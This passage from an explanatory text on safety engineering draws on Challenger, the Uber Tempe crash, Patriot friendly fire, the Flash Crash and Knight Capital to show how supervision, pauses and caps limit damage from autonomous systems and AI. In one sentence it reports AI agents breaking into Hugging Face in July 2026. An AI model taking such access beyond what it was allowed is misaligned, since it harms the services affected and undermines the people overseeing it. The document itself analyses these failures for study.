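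### *Challenger*

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" for the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety rule because earlier ones did no visible harm. She developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets, and the design assumed that hot gas would not damage them. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas eroded one. Engineers studied the damage, calculated that the joint would have held even with more erosion, and accepted the risk. When later flights brought worse damage, they judged it against the damage they had already accepted. NASA claimed a safety factor of three because one ring had eroded by only a third of its radius. Richard Feynman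 objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all, so the erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the booster manufacturer, recommended waiting because the cold might stiffen the O-ring seals. They had no data from launches below 53°F. According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), pressure to keep to the schedule had reversed the burden of proof, so the engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe. Thiokol's managers overruled them.

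The engineers had compared only the flights with damaged rings, and those flights showed no clear link between damage and temperature. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage. All four launches at 63°F or below had ring damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, there would be about a one in 300 chance that the seven flights with damage included all four of the coldest.

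The shuttle had returned safely from all 24 earlier flights, which reassured managers more than it should have. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a loss show only that the loss rate is below about one in eight, with 95 per cent confidence.

Vaughan concluded that the managers had followed NASA's rules and believed the launch was safe. The commission was harsher and criticised managers for repeatedly waiving a launch restriction related to the seals without telling the most senior officials. These findings are compatible because NASA's procedures allowed the waivers. If Vaughan is right, punishing people who break rules would not have prevented the accident.

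### Drift at AI companies

Barkett and colleagues argue that four pressures behind *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes also exist at the companies building advanced AI.

| Pressure | Earlier case | What they cite from AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to deliver | NASA's delayed launch schedule | Competition between companies and between the United States and China |
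| False reassurance from past success | Safe flights with damaged O-rings | Models that pass safety tests and later behave in worrying ways |
| Information that doesn't reach decision-makers | Informal workarounds at Three Mile Island | Safety researchers who resigned, saying that products came first |
| Weak independent oversight | Boeing employees who certified Boeing's aircraft | Companies that write, run and enforce their own safety tests |

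The evidence in the last column shows that AI companies work under conditions in which standards could slip, but not that standards have slipped. Vaughan used NASA's records to trace one kind of damage from flight to flight and show how engineers came to accept it, but Barkett and colleagues have no such record for an AI company. They admit that "consistency is not proof" and that the resignations and revised safety policies would also fit companies that are learning. OpenAI missed early signals before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which is different from noticing such signals and coming to accept them.

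The comparison is also limited because Barkett and colleagues chose only organisations that had disasters, so they can't say how often the same pressures do no harm. Another weakness is that AI developers have few settled safety standards, so it is hard to say what counts as a departure from them. Barkett and colleagues reply that the lack of standards makes matters worse, because whatever the industry does becomes the standard.

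They propose that researchers test their argument by recording every time a company loosened or tightened its published safety policies. These revisions should follow new safety findings if companies are learning, and competitors' moves if standards are drifting. The test is worth doing, but AI companies release models so often that almost any revision will come soon after a rival's release. Researchers would therefore have to show that loosening follows those releases more often than tightening does.

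### When to follow the rule

*Working to Rule, or Working Safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) reviews research on safety rules and describes two models of how rules work. In the first, experts work out the safest method in advance, and managers treat any departure as an error to suppress through training, supervision and penalties. In the second, a rule can never describe the work completely, so skilled people have to adapt it to the situation. Sidney Dekker points out in *Failure to Adapt or Adaptations That Fail* (2003) that workers can go wrong by following a rule that doesn't fit the situation or by changing a rule that fits.

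Following the emergency plan proved fatal for many workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. The plan told them to gather in the accommodation block and wait for rescue, but smoke and flames kept helicopters away, and about 80 people died in the block. Many of the survivors had ignored the plan and climbed or jumped into the sea.

Strict compliance makes most sense when other people depend on a step and the person who skips it can't see the consequences. The Black Hawk pilots could not tell from the cockpit that the fighters were using another frequency. Adaptation makes more sense when the person at the scene can see that a rule no longer serves its purpose and that a safer action is available. Carrier crews, for example, may stop a landing without asking.

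Hale and Borys recommend that organisations treat departures as a reason to review the rule. If the Army had formally asked to send helicopters in before the fighters, someone would have had to consider what to tell the fighter pilots. But a formal review is not enough. NASA repeatedly reviewed the O-ring damage and accepted it each time. Reviewers also need to be independent of the schedule and to ask for evidence that the new practice is safe.

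### Situations that nobody foresaw

Even perfect compliance offers limited protection against system accidents, because procedures cover only the situations their writers imagined. At Three Mile Island, the rule against letting the pressurizer fill made sense in normal operation but led to disaster when a valve stuck open.

Procedures for single faults can also conflict when several things fail at once. In November 2010 an engine burst on a Qantas Airbus A380 soon after it left Singapore, and the fragments damaged wiring and fuel tanks. The aircraft's computers displayed dozens of fault messages with instructions for each, and the five pilots in the cockpit needed about 50 minutes to work through them. One set of instructions called for moving fuel between tanks to balance the aircraft. The pilots had enough time to think this through and decided not to do it, because they could no longer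 trust the damaged fuel system. They landed safely with 469 people on board.

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, US nuclear plants rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators no longer have to work out which accident is happening before they act. Operators now respond to symptoms, such as too little cooling, with steps that should help whatever the cause. This works because the many possible failures lead to far fewer dangerous conditions, and engineers can prepare for those. But operators still need instruments that show the condition correctly, and enough time to respond. For a fast autonomous system, the equivalent instruction might be to stop the machine whenever it does something unexplained, which is useful only if someone is watching and can act in time.

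## Human supervisors as the last safeguard

Regulators and armed forces often approve an autonomous system on condition that a person watches it and can intervene. According to the NTSB, when Uber began testing self-driving cars in Arizona, the state's only rule on how the cars operated was that someone inside or outside the car should direct it if necessary. The Pentagon's directive exempts some defensive weapons from senior review partly because an operator supervises them. Human supervision makes a system safer only if the supervisor can notice trouble, understand it, decide what to do and act before anyone is hurt.

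### A time budget

Those four tasks have to fit into the time before harm occurs, minus the time the machine needs to respond:

notice + understand + decide + act ≤ time until harm − machine's response time

Suppose a car is travelling at about 45 mph when a pedestrian steps into the road 243 feet ahead. Hard braking stops the car in about 73 feet, which leaves the driver 170 feet, or 2.6 seconds, to start braking. A missile defence crew has longer. After a Patriot battery shot down a British aircraft in 2003, a UK inquiry quoted in *Machine Failing* found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

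The times for each step below are only illustrative.

| | Car | Missile battery |
|---|---|---|
| **Time available** | 2.6 seconds | 60 seconds |
| **Notice** | 0.5 | 5 |
| **Understand** | 0.5 | 20 (check speed, height and identification signal) |
| **Decide** | 0.2 | 25 (ask headquarters) |
| **Act** | 0.3 | 5 |
| **Time to spare** | 1.1 seconds | 5 seconds |

A driver who looks down at a phone for two seconds as the pedestrian appears can't stop in time. The battery's crew has more time but must also find out more. If three targets appear in the same minute, the crew has 20 seconds for each and can't call headquarters about all of them.

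### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then expect those people to take over when the automation fails. By then the operators are out of practice, and the fault is probably unusual and needs more skill than normal work. The rest of the time they have to watch a machine that rarely goes wrong, which people can't do attentively for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

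*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that skills fade with the use of AI. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after doctors there began using AI for other patients. The share that found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

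### Experiments on complacency and automation bias

Automation complacency means monitoring a machine too little because it usually works. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked volunteers to steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while a computer dealt with engine faults. The volunteers also had to catch any faults the computer missed. They caught 33 per cent of these when the computer's reliability stayed constant, and 82 per cent when it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. Volunteers who only had to monitor the engine caught nearly all of them.

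Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with gauges that were always right. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without one. When it recommended a wrong action, about 65 per cent followed the advice even though the gauges contradicted it.

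Experts are also susceptible to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group chose the right rating for 80 per cent of scans when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

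Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did slightly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the person was more accurate than the AI and worsen them when the AI was more accurate. This is a concern for human supervision because organisations often automate a task because the machine does it better. But the experiments mostly measured average accuracy, and a supervisor who makes routine decisions slightly worse could still be worth having to help prevent a rare disaster.

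The NTSB concludes from this research that the better an automated system is, the more likely its operator is to become complacent. Better automation can still be safer overall. Suppose one machine fails on one trip in 100 and its supervisor misses a fifth of the failures, so that it crashes once in 500 trips. A better machine fails once in 10,000 trips, but its more complacent supervisor misses four fifths of the failures, so it crashes once in 12,500. Assuming that the supervisor stays as alert as before would wrongly predict one crash in 50,000 trips.

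### The Patriot shootdowns

In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot air defence system won't fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, so a slow or confused crew allows the shot by default. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is more crowded and the computer is more likely to mistake one object for another.

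Hawley, a US Army psychologist, had worked on the Patriot missile system since the late 1970s. When the Army fielded the system in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. But Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War arrived too fast for the semi-automatic mode, so crews switched to automatic. After the war, the Army kept relying on automatic mode while reducing crews' training and experience. Hawley urged caution in 1992 and wrote a paper on the dangers, but did not persuade the Army.

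On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew's rules allowed them to fire at such a missile in self-defence, and the Patriot shot down the Tornado, killing both airmen. Two days later, another Patriot battery's radar locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile without hurting anyone.

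After the Tornado incident, commanders put the launchers on standby to allow a second check before any launch, but they left the control computers in automatic mode. About a week after the F-16 incident, radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screens. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once. The interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

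Hawley considers such incidents normal accidents in Perrow's sense. That description fits the F/A-18 shootdown well, because the commanders' new safeguard turned an order to prepare into an order to fire, but it fits the Tornado shootdown badly. *Machine Failing* reports that operational tests had already shown that a Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army had neither fixed the problem nor included it in training.

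The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success. Crews fired at all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine did any damage. But the board identified three shortcomings behind the friendly fire:

- The radio system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises.
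- Patriot batteries and other air defences shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone".
- Patriot's operation was largely automatic, and the Army trained crews to trust its software. That suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the nine missiles came amid 41,000 coalition flights.

With so many friendly flights, false alarms will make up a large share of even a very accurate system's targets. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, about one per 20,000 flights, but these were 18 per cent of the system's 11 engagements. *Machine Failing* puts the share at 25 per cent, or three out of 12, because it includes the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot didn't fire.

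The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, fixing the identification system and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. More control would have helped the Tornado's crew only if the Patriot operators had reason to doubt the computer. Better identification and safe corridors would give operators that reason.

Hawley puts much of the blame on the Army, which trained Patriot crews with rote drills, moved them to other jobs before they became expert, and encouraged them to trust the system without question. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

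Ding again blames late testing with users, this time in Raytheon's development of the Patriot's software. He doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference, because they had so little time and information. His argument is convincing for the Tornado but less so for the F/A-18, because an officer who had practised with launchers on standby might have known what "ready" would do. Ding's account also overlaps with Hawley's, since Ding cites Hawley's criticism of how the Pentagon buys weapons.

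### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental software was driving the car, a Volvo, while one operator sat behind the wheel. The NTSB reconstructed what the software did.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Judged that it was not in the car's path |
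| 5.2 | Unknown object | Assumed that it was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, changing several times | Assumed that it was stationary or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Assumed the same |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised an emergency but held back from braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

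Each time the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it never detected that Herzberg was walking steadily across the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to watch for such pedestrians.

Uber deliberately built in the delay that began 1.2 seconds before impact because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. In an emergency, the software waited one second before acting and didn't warn the operator during that time. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the crash, not to make the impact less severe. By the time the alert sounded, the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg.

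The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg moved. The car's emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

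The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving and looked up again only about one second before the impact. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, but the show began before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not simply fade during a dull drive.

An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash. When the car came out of a bend, Herzberg was 243 feet away and entering the next lane, with nothing blocking the view. The NTSB calculated that the operator could have stopped in time by braking hard within 1.9 seconds. That limit seems slightly too strict, because the NTSB appears to have subtracted the full stopping time from the 3.9 seconds left before impact. A braking car takes longer to reach the same point, so the operator had about 2.6 seconds. Earlier in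 the trip, she had taken three seconds to take control after an alert. Even braking that late might have saved Herzberg, who according to police calculations needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to be clear of the car.

Uber originally put two people in each test car. About five months before the crash, after a new tablet made it easier to record the software's mistakes, it cut this to one so that it could run more cars. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, such as Cruise, used two. Uber's cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the video. The few checks they made in the year before the crash caught 18 operators using phones against the rules. The company had no formal safety plan, safety division or dedicated safety manager.

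In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Macrae (2022) says that Uber's design depended on constant human vigilance, which is inherently unreliable, and that removing the second person left nobody else in the car to encourage good habits. In 2016 Uber had used the operator as a reason for lighter regulation, arguing that California's rules for self-driving cars didn't suit its vehicles because they needed a human operator at all times. It later relied on the operator instead of automatic emergency braking, but did little to make sure she was watching.

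The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. The oversight matters more for preventing another crash, because no company can count on all of its operators watching the road every night. When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two people in each car, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also limited the cars to 25 mph, which would give an operator about six seconds to react over the same 243 feet, instead of 2.6.

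### When supervision works

People can supervise automation well if they get few alarms, have enough time, and have trained with realistic faults. In a rehearsal about two weeks before the Apollo 11 moon landing in July 1969, a guidance computer alarm led flight controllers to abandon a landing that could have continued. They then listed every such alarm with the correct response. During the real landing, the computer raised a similar alarm that the astronauts didn't recognise. Within about half a minute, the controllers worked out that the computer was overloaded but still doing its essential work, and told the crew to go on. Neil Armstrong later saw that the computer was steering towards a crater surrounded by boulders, so he took over and landed beyond it.

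These supervisors were watching a single landing that lasted minutes, and they had trained for it intensively. The operator in Tempe had completed the same test route 73 times. Staying alert through months of uneventful shifts is much harder, and good training doesn't fully solve that problem.

Designers can make the supervisor's task easier by having the machine stop and request help, as Waymo's cars do when they contact a remote assistant. But this works only if the machine recognises that it is in trouble, which Uber's software did only 1.2 seconds before the impact. In a mass missile attack there may be no time to request help, and Hawley accepts that a highly automatic mode is then necessary.

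### What an approver should ask

Before counting a person as a safeguard, an approver should ask:

- How much time will the supervisor have in the worst plausible case, and how long do ordinary operators take in unannounced trials near the end of a shift?
- What does the machine do if nobody responds?
- What can the supervisor see that the machine can't? An operator who sees only the computer's label for an aircraft has no way to check it.
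- What other work does the supervisor have, and how many machines must one person watch?
- How often does the supervisor practise on unexpected faults? Some airport X-ray machines insert fake images of weapons among real bags, so that screeners see threats often enough to keep looking for them.
- Who checks that the supervisor is paying attention, and can the supervisor stop the work? According to Macrae, Uber's operators could not halt testing over a safety concern.

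An approver can also use planted faults to measure how much protection supervision gives. If operators catch 60 per cent of them, 40 per cent of the machine's failures will still get through, and the machine has to be safe enough despite those failures. To show with 95 per cent confidence that operators miss fewer than one fault in ten, a tester needs them to catch 29 planted faults in a row. The faults should resemble real ones and come without warning, because operators who expect a test will be more alert than usual. If nobody can supply a measured catch rate, the approver should judge the machine as though it were unsupervised.

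## Limits on how fast and how far a failure can spread

A machine whose supervisor misses some of its failures can still be acceptable if each failure does little damage. Suppose a faulty machine takes *r* harmful actions a minute, runs for *t* minutes before something stops it, and can take at most *N* actions in total. If each action does harm *h*, the damage is at most

*h* × (the smaller of *r* × *t* and *N*)

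A weeding robot that mistakes a crop for weeds and sprays 50 plants a minute will ruin 3,000 in an hour. Its owner can reduce the damage in four ways without knowing why the robot might fail.

| Precaution | What it does | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stops the machine long enough for someone to check it | It waits for the farmer's approval every five minutes, so it ruins at most 250 plants at a time |
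| Cap on quantity | Limits the total number of actions | Its tank holds enough weedkiller for 500 plants |
| Limit on area or duration | Restricts where or how long the machine works | It switches off at the edge of one field |
| Isolation | Keeps a fault in one part from reaching the others | Each robot on the farm gets new software on a different day |

All four precautions loosen the coupling that Perrow blamed for normal accidents. Financial markets offer the most precise evidence of how well these precautions work, because computers record the time of every trade.

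### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US stock prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed the events in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

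| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A fund company's program starts to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-speed trading firms that had bought some of these contracts resell them, and the price falls 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The high-speed firms trade 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7 per cent |
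| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| About 2:51 | The fund company's program stops selling |

The program's target was 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. When the high-speed firms passed contracts back and forth, volume rose and the program sold faster, even though the extra volume did not come from new buyers. By 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 per cent of the morning's level. At its average pace up to then, the program alone could have filled those orders in about 24 seconds.

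The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-Mini market, had set its computers to pause trading automatically to prevent a cascade of falling prices. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, explains that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the five-second pause, which gave buyers time to return. After the pause, the program sold its roughly 40,000 remaining contracts more than twice as fast as before, yet the price rose. This is good evidence that the pause helped by bringing back buyers.

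CME Group disputed the regulators' account of the cause, arguing that the program's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the day's trading (*CME Questions SEC-CFTC Flash Crash Conclusions*, 2010). That is a weak defence, because the program's effect depended on how many buyers were left when it was selling. But the program may not have been the only cause. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, including on that day, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016.

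Trading in individual stocks broke down just as the E-Mini began to recover. Many firms that normally buy from anyone who wants to sell had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp fall. Their staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, and some feared a disaster they had not yet heard about. It was sensible for each firm to stop, but so many stopped together that some sellers found no real buyers. These sellers' orders matched "stub quotes", token offers to buy for as little as a penny that firms posted only because the rules required them to quote a price. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier. Even so, over 98 per cent of the shares traded in those 20 minutes sold within 10 per cent of their earlier price.

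The five-second pause in E-Mini trading applied to everyone in that market at once, while stock exchanges each had their own rules. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in falling stocks, but other exchanges kept trading them. Euromoney's *FX comment* quotes the SEC's chair as saying that such differences made the disruption worse. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members of the regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, which people need time to read and understand.

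### Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 a software fault cost it more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to Power Peg, a program Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

Knight Capital's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router's Power Peg function originally counted the shares it bought or sold, so that it would stop when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't retest Power Peg. In 2012 it wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August, and reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician installed the new code on only seven of the router's eight servers.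 Knight had no written procedure requiring anyone to check the installation.

When the market opened, the eighth server received the signal, started Power Peg and kept sending orders without counting them. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own.

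Knight had a chance to catch the fault before trading began. From about 8:01 a.m., its systems sent staff 97 e-mails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled". The firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but it had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so an automatic cut-off at the limit would have acted almost immediately. Instead, Knight relied on people watching a screen that didn't display the limits and was slow to update when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the market opened, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router.

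The technology team looked for the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run Power Peg too. Disconnecting the whole router would have isolated the fault even if nobody understood it. Knight had also installed the new code on a few servers at a time, a common way to keep a bad update from spreading, but this probably gave no warning because the orders that used the signal did not start until 1 August.

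An SEC rule adopted in 2010 already required firms like Knight to block orders that would exceed a preset financial limit. Knight's compliance staff had concluded from a review that its controls met the rule, but they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

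### The trading halts of 24 August 2015

After the Flash Crash, US regulators and exchanges introduced trading pauses for individual stocks. Since 2013 the rules have set a price band around each stock's average price over the previous five minutes, typically 5 per cent either way for large companies and 10 per cent for most others. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops on every exchange for at least five minutes.

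Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015), at the fund manager BlackRock, call 24 August 2015 the first true opportunity to assess these reforms. Fears about China's economy had pushed share prices down around the world. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that the E-Mini had fallen by 5 per cent, the most its rules allowed, before US stock trading opened. Its price could therefore no longer show how much further traders expected share prices to fall.

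Trading halted 1,278 times that day. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* attributes all these halts to 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose shares trade like those of a company. But 1,278 is probably the total for all securities, since Markets Media quotes an estimate that exchange-traded funds had over 1,000 halts, about 85 per cent of the total. Even at 1,000 halts, the 327 products averaged about three each.

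Trading firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its stocks. If the fund becomes too cheap, they buy it and sell the stocks. That morning, trading in some stocks was paused and others had not yet opened, so the firms could not be sure what a fund was worth or sell all of its stocks. One large fund tracking the S&P 500 fell 26 per cent at its lowest point, while another tracking the same index fell about 8 per cent.

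The halts could also slow the recovery. Suppose a fund is worth $100, but a rush of sellers has pushed its price down to $70, and the price can rise by only 10 per cent before trading pauses. Trading then pauses at $77, $84.70 and $93.17. The fund needs at least 15 minutes of pauses to get back to $100, and anyone who sells in the meantime gets too little. Financial Advisor reports that SEC staff also blamed market orders, which trade at whatever price is available, for adding to the selling.

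Exchanges changed the rules in 2016 and 2017. If a stock has no opening trade, its first price band now uses the previous day's closing price. After a pause, other exchanges must wait for the stock's main exchange to reopen trading. If buy and sell orders are still too far apart after five minutes, the main exchange extends the pause and allows a wider range of reopening prices. In the example above, the fund could then return to $100 in one longer pause instead of several short ones.

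### March 2020

A separate set of rules halts trading across the whole US stock market when prices fall too far. Exchanges introduced these rules after the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 per cent in a day. Connault, writing for the stock exchange IEX, notes that they stopped trading only once before 2020, in 1997. In the Flash Crash the Dow fell about 9 per cent at its lowest, just short of the 10 per cent then needed for a halt. Under the thresholds used since 2013, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent, stops again if it falls 13 per cent, and ends for the day if it falls 20 per cent.

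As the Covid-19 pandemic spread, the S&P 500 reached the 7 per cent limit four times, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Preparing for Market Disruption Circuit Breakers and Discretionary Trading Halts* (2020). All four halts came within eight trading days in March. The index never reached the 13 per cent limit, but it finished three of the four days lower than when trading stopped. A five-second pause had been enough in 2010 because no news justified the last plunge, whereas in 2020 investors had good reason to think that companies were worth less, and a pause could only give them time to estimate the loss in value.

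A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the four halts had worked as intended, and the SEC made the rules permanent the next year. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

China's new rules in January 2016 stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. After the first halt, investors had a strong reason to sell before the market closed for the day. It closed early on two of the first four days, and regulators then suspended the rules. The first two US limits are three times as far apart, and the second doesn't close the market for the day, so American investors have less reason to rush to sell.

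### Four radar-hunting weapons

Scharre applies similar reasoning to weapons. A weapon's damage potential, the harm it could do before anyone stops it, depends on the size of its warhead, how fast it attacks, how far and how long it can travel, and how many shots it carries.

He compares four weapons that attack enemy radars. Two exist: the HARM missile and the Harpy, a small flying bomb that circles while it searches for a target. The other two are hypothetical drones that could return to base. He assumes all four have the same fault, which makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

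| Weapon | Time in the air | Who chooses the target | Likely damage from the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | About 4.5 minutes | The operator, before launch | One wrong target close to the intended one |
| Harpy | Over 2.5 hours | The weapon, anywhere in a wide area | One wrong target for each Harpy in the air |
| Drone with human approval | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | The operator approves each target | One wrong target, if the operator then stops the attacks |
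| Drone without human approval | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | The drone, possibly across thousands of miles | A wrong target for every missile it carries |

The HARM and the Harpy can each destroy only one target, but the Harpy has over 30 times as long to find a wrong one. Operators can stop launching more Harpies, but may not be able to recall those already in the air. A drone that can attack without human approval is more dangerous than either because it can attack more than once. If 20 such drones carried four missiles each and shared the same fault, they could hit 80 wrong targets, while 20 Harpies could hit 20.

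In 2003, a US F-16 pilot mistakenly destroyed a Patriot battery with a HARM. Having a pilot approve the launch did not prevent the error, but the missile's limits kept the damage to that one battery.

Scharre's case for the drone with human approval depends on the operator noticing that something is wrong. He suggests that the drone send back an image of the target and its surroundings. The image would help if a fault made the drone aim at a hospital's equipment, but it would help less if a friendly radar looked like an enemy one.

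A weapon can also attack a genuine enemy radar at the wrong time. A Harpy can't return to base, so launching it is a decision to attack, but a commander might send a reusable drone to patrol during a crisis, before any fighting has begun. If nobody has to approve its attacks, the drone could in effect start the war.

### When a limit defeats the purpose

The Harpy can find radars when its operators know only roughly where to look, but the long flight and wide search area this requires also make it dangerous. If its designers cut its flight to four and a half minutes, it would be little better than a HARM. Scharre notes that armed forces may want autonomous weapons because they react quickly and can keep fighting when an enemy jams their radio links. A drone that had to stop whenever it lost contact would be safer in an accident, but an enemy could stop it by jamming its link.

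Stock markets can pause trading because most investors lose little by waiting five minutes. An incoming missile can cover 7.5 kilometres in five seconds, so a missile defence that paused for that long might fire too late. Caps have a similar drawback. A battery that can fire only two interceptors before asking permission can't shoot down many friendly aircraft, but it could fail against an attack by ten missiles.

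Designers can reduce this conflict by making a limit depend on the situation. The battery could fire without approval at objects that come straight at it faster than any aircraft can fly, and need approval for everything else. This would protect friendly aircraft only if the computer measured speed and direction correctly, so the battery would still need a cap in case of a faulty sensor. The choice is easier for a trading firm. Knight had no good reason to let an account with a $2 million limit take on billions of dollars of shares.

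### Why rivals may refuse to slow down

An exchange can pause all trading because its traders use its computers, but no one can impose a pause on two hostile armed forces. Suppose two navies each wait ten seconds for an officer to confirm an attack before returning fire. If one navy cuts its delay to one second, the other may lose ships before it can respond, so it has a reason to cut its own delay. Both navies then have less time to recognise a false alarm, and neither is better protected than before. AI companies face a similar problem when they consider pausing training while their competitors continue.

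Two fast systems could also trigger each other, as the selling program and the high-speed firms did in 2010. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists such a "flash war" among the possible causes of failure in autonomous weapons. Experts have discussed this possibility, but there is no known case. The Flash Crash shows that such a loop can grow within minutes, and war has no equivalent of an exchange that can stop the loop or cancel its results.

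Rivals sometimes accept limits when both fear an accident. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would keep clear of each other and not simulate attacks, and each side could see whether the other complied. A rule in a weapon's software that makes it wait before firing is much harder to check. Inspectors could count a drone's missiles and estimate its range from its size and fuel, so rivals would probably find it easier to agree on limits on missiles and range than on a delay.

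## Correcting a system after accidents and near misses

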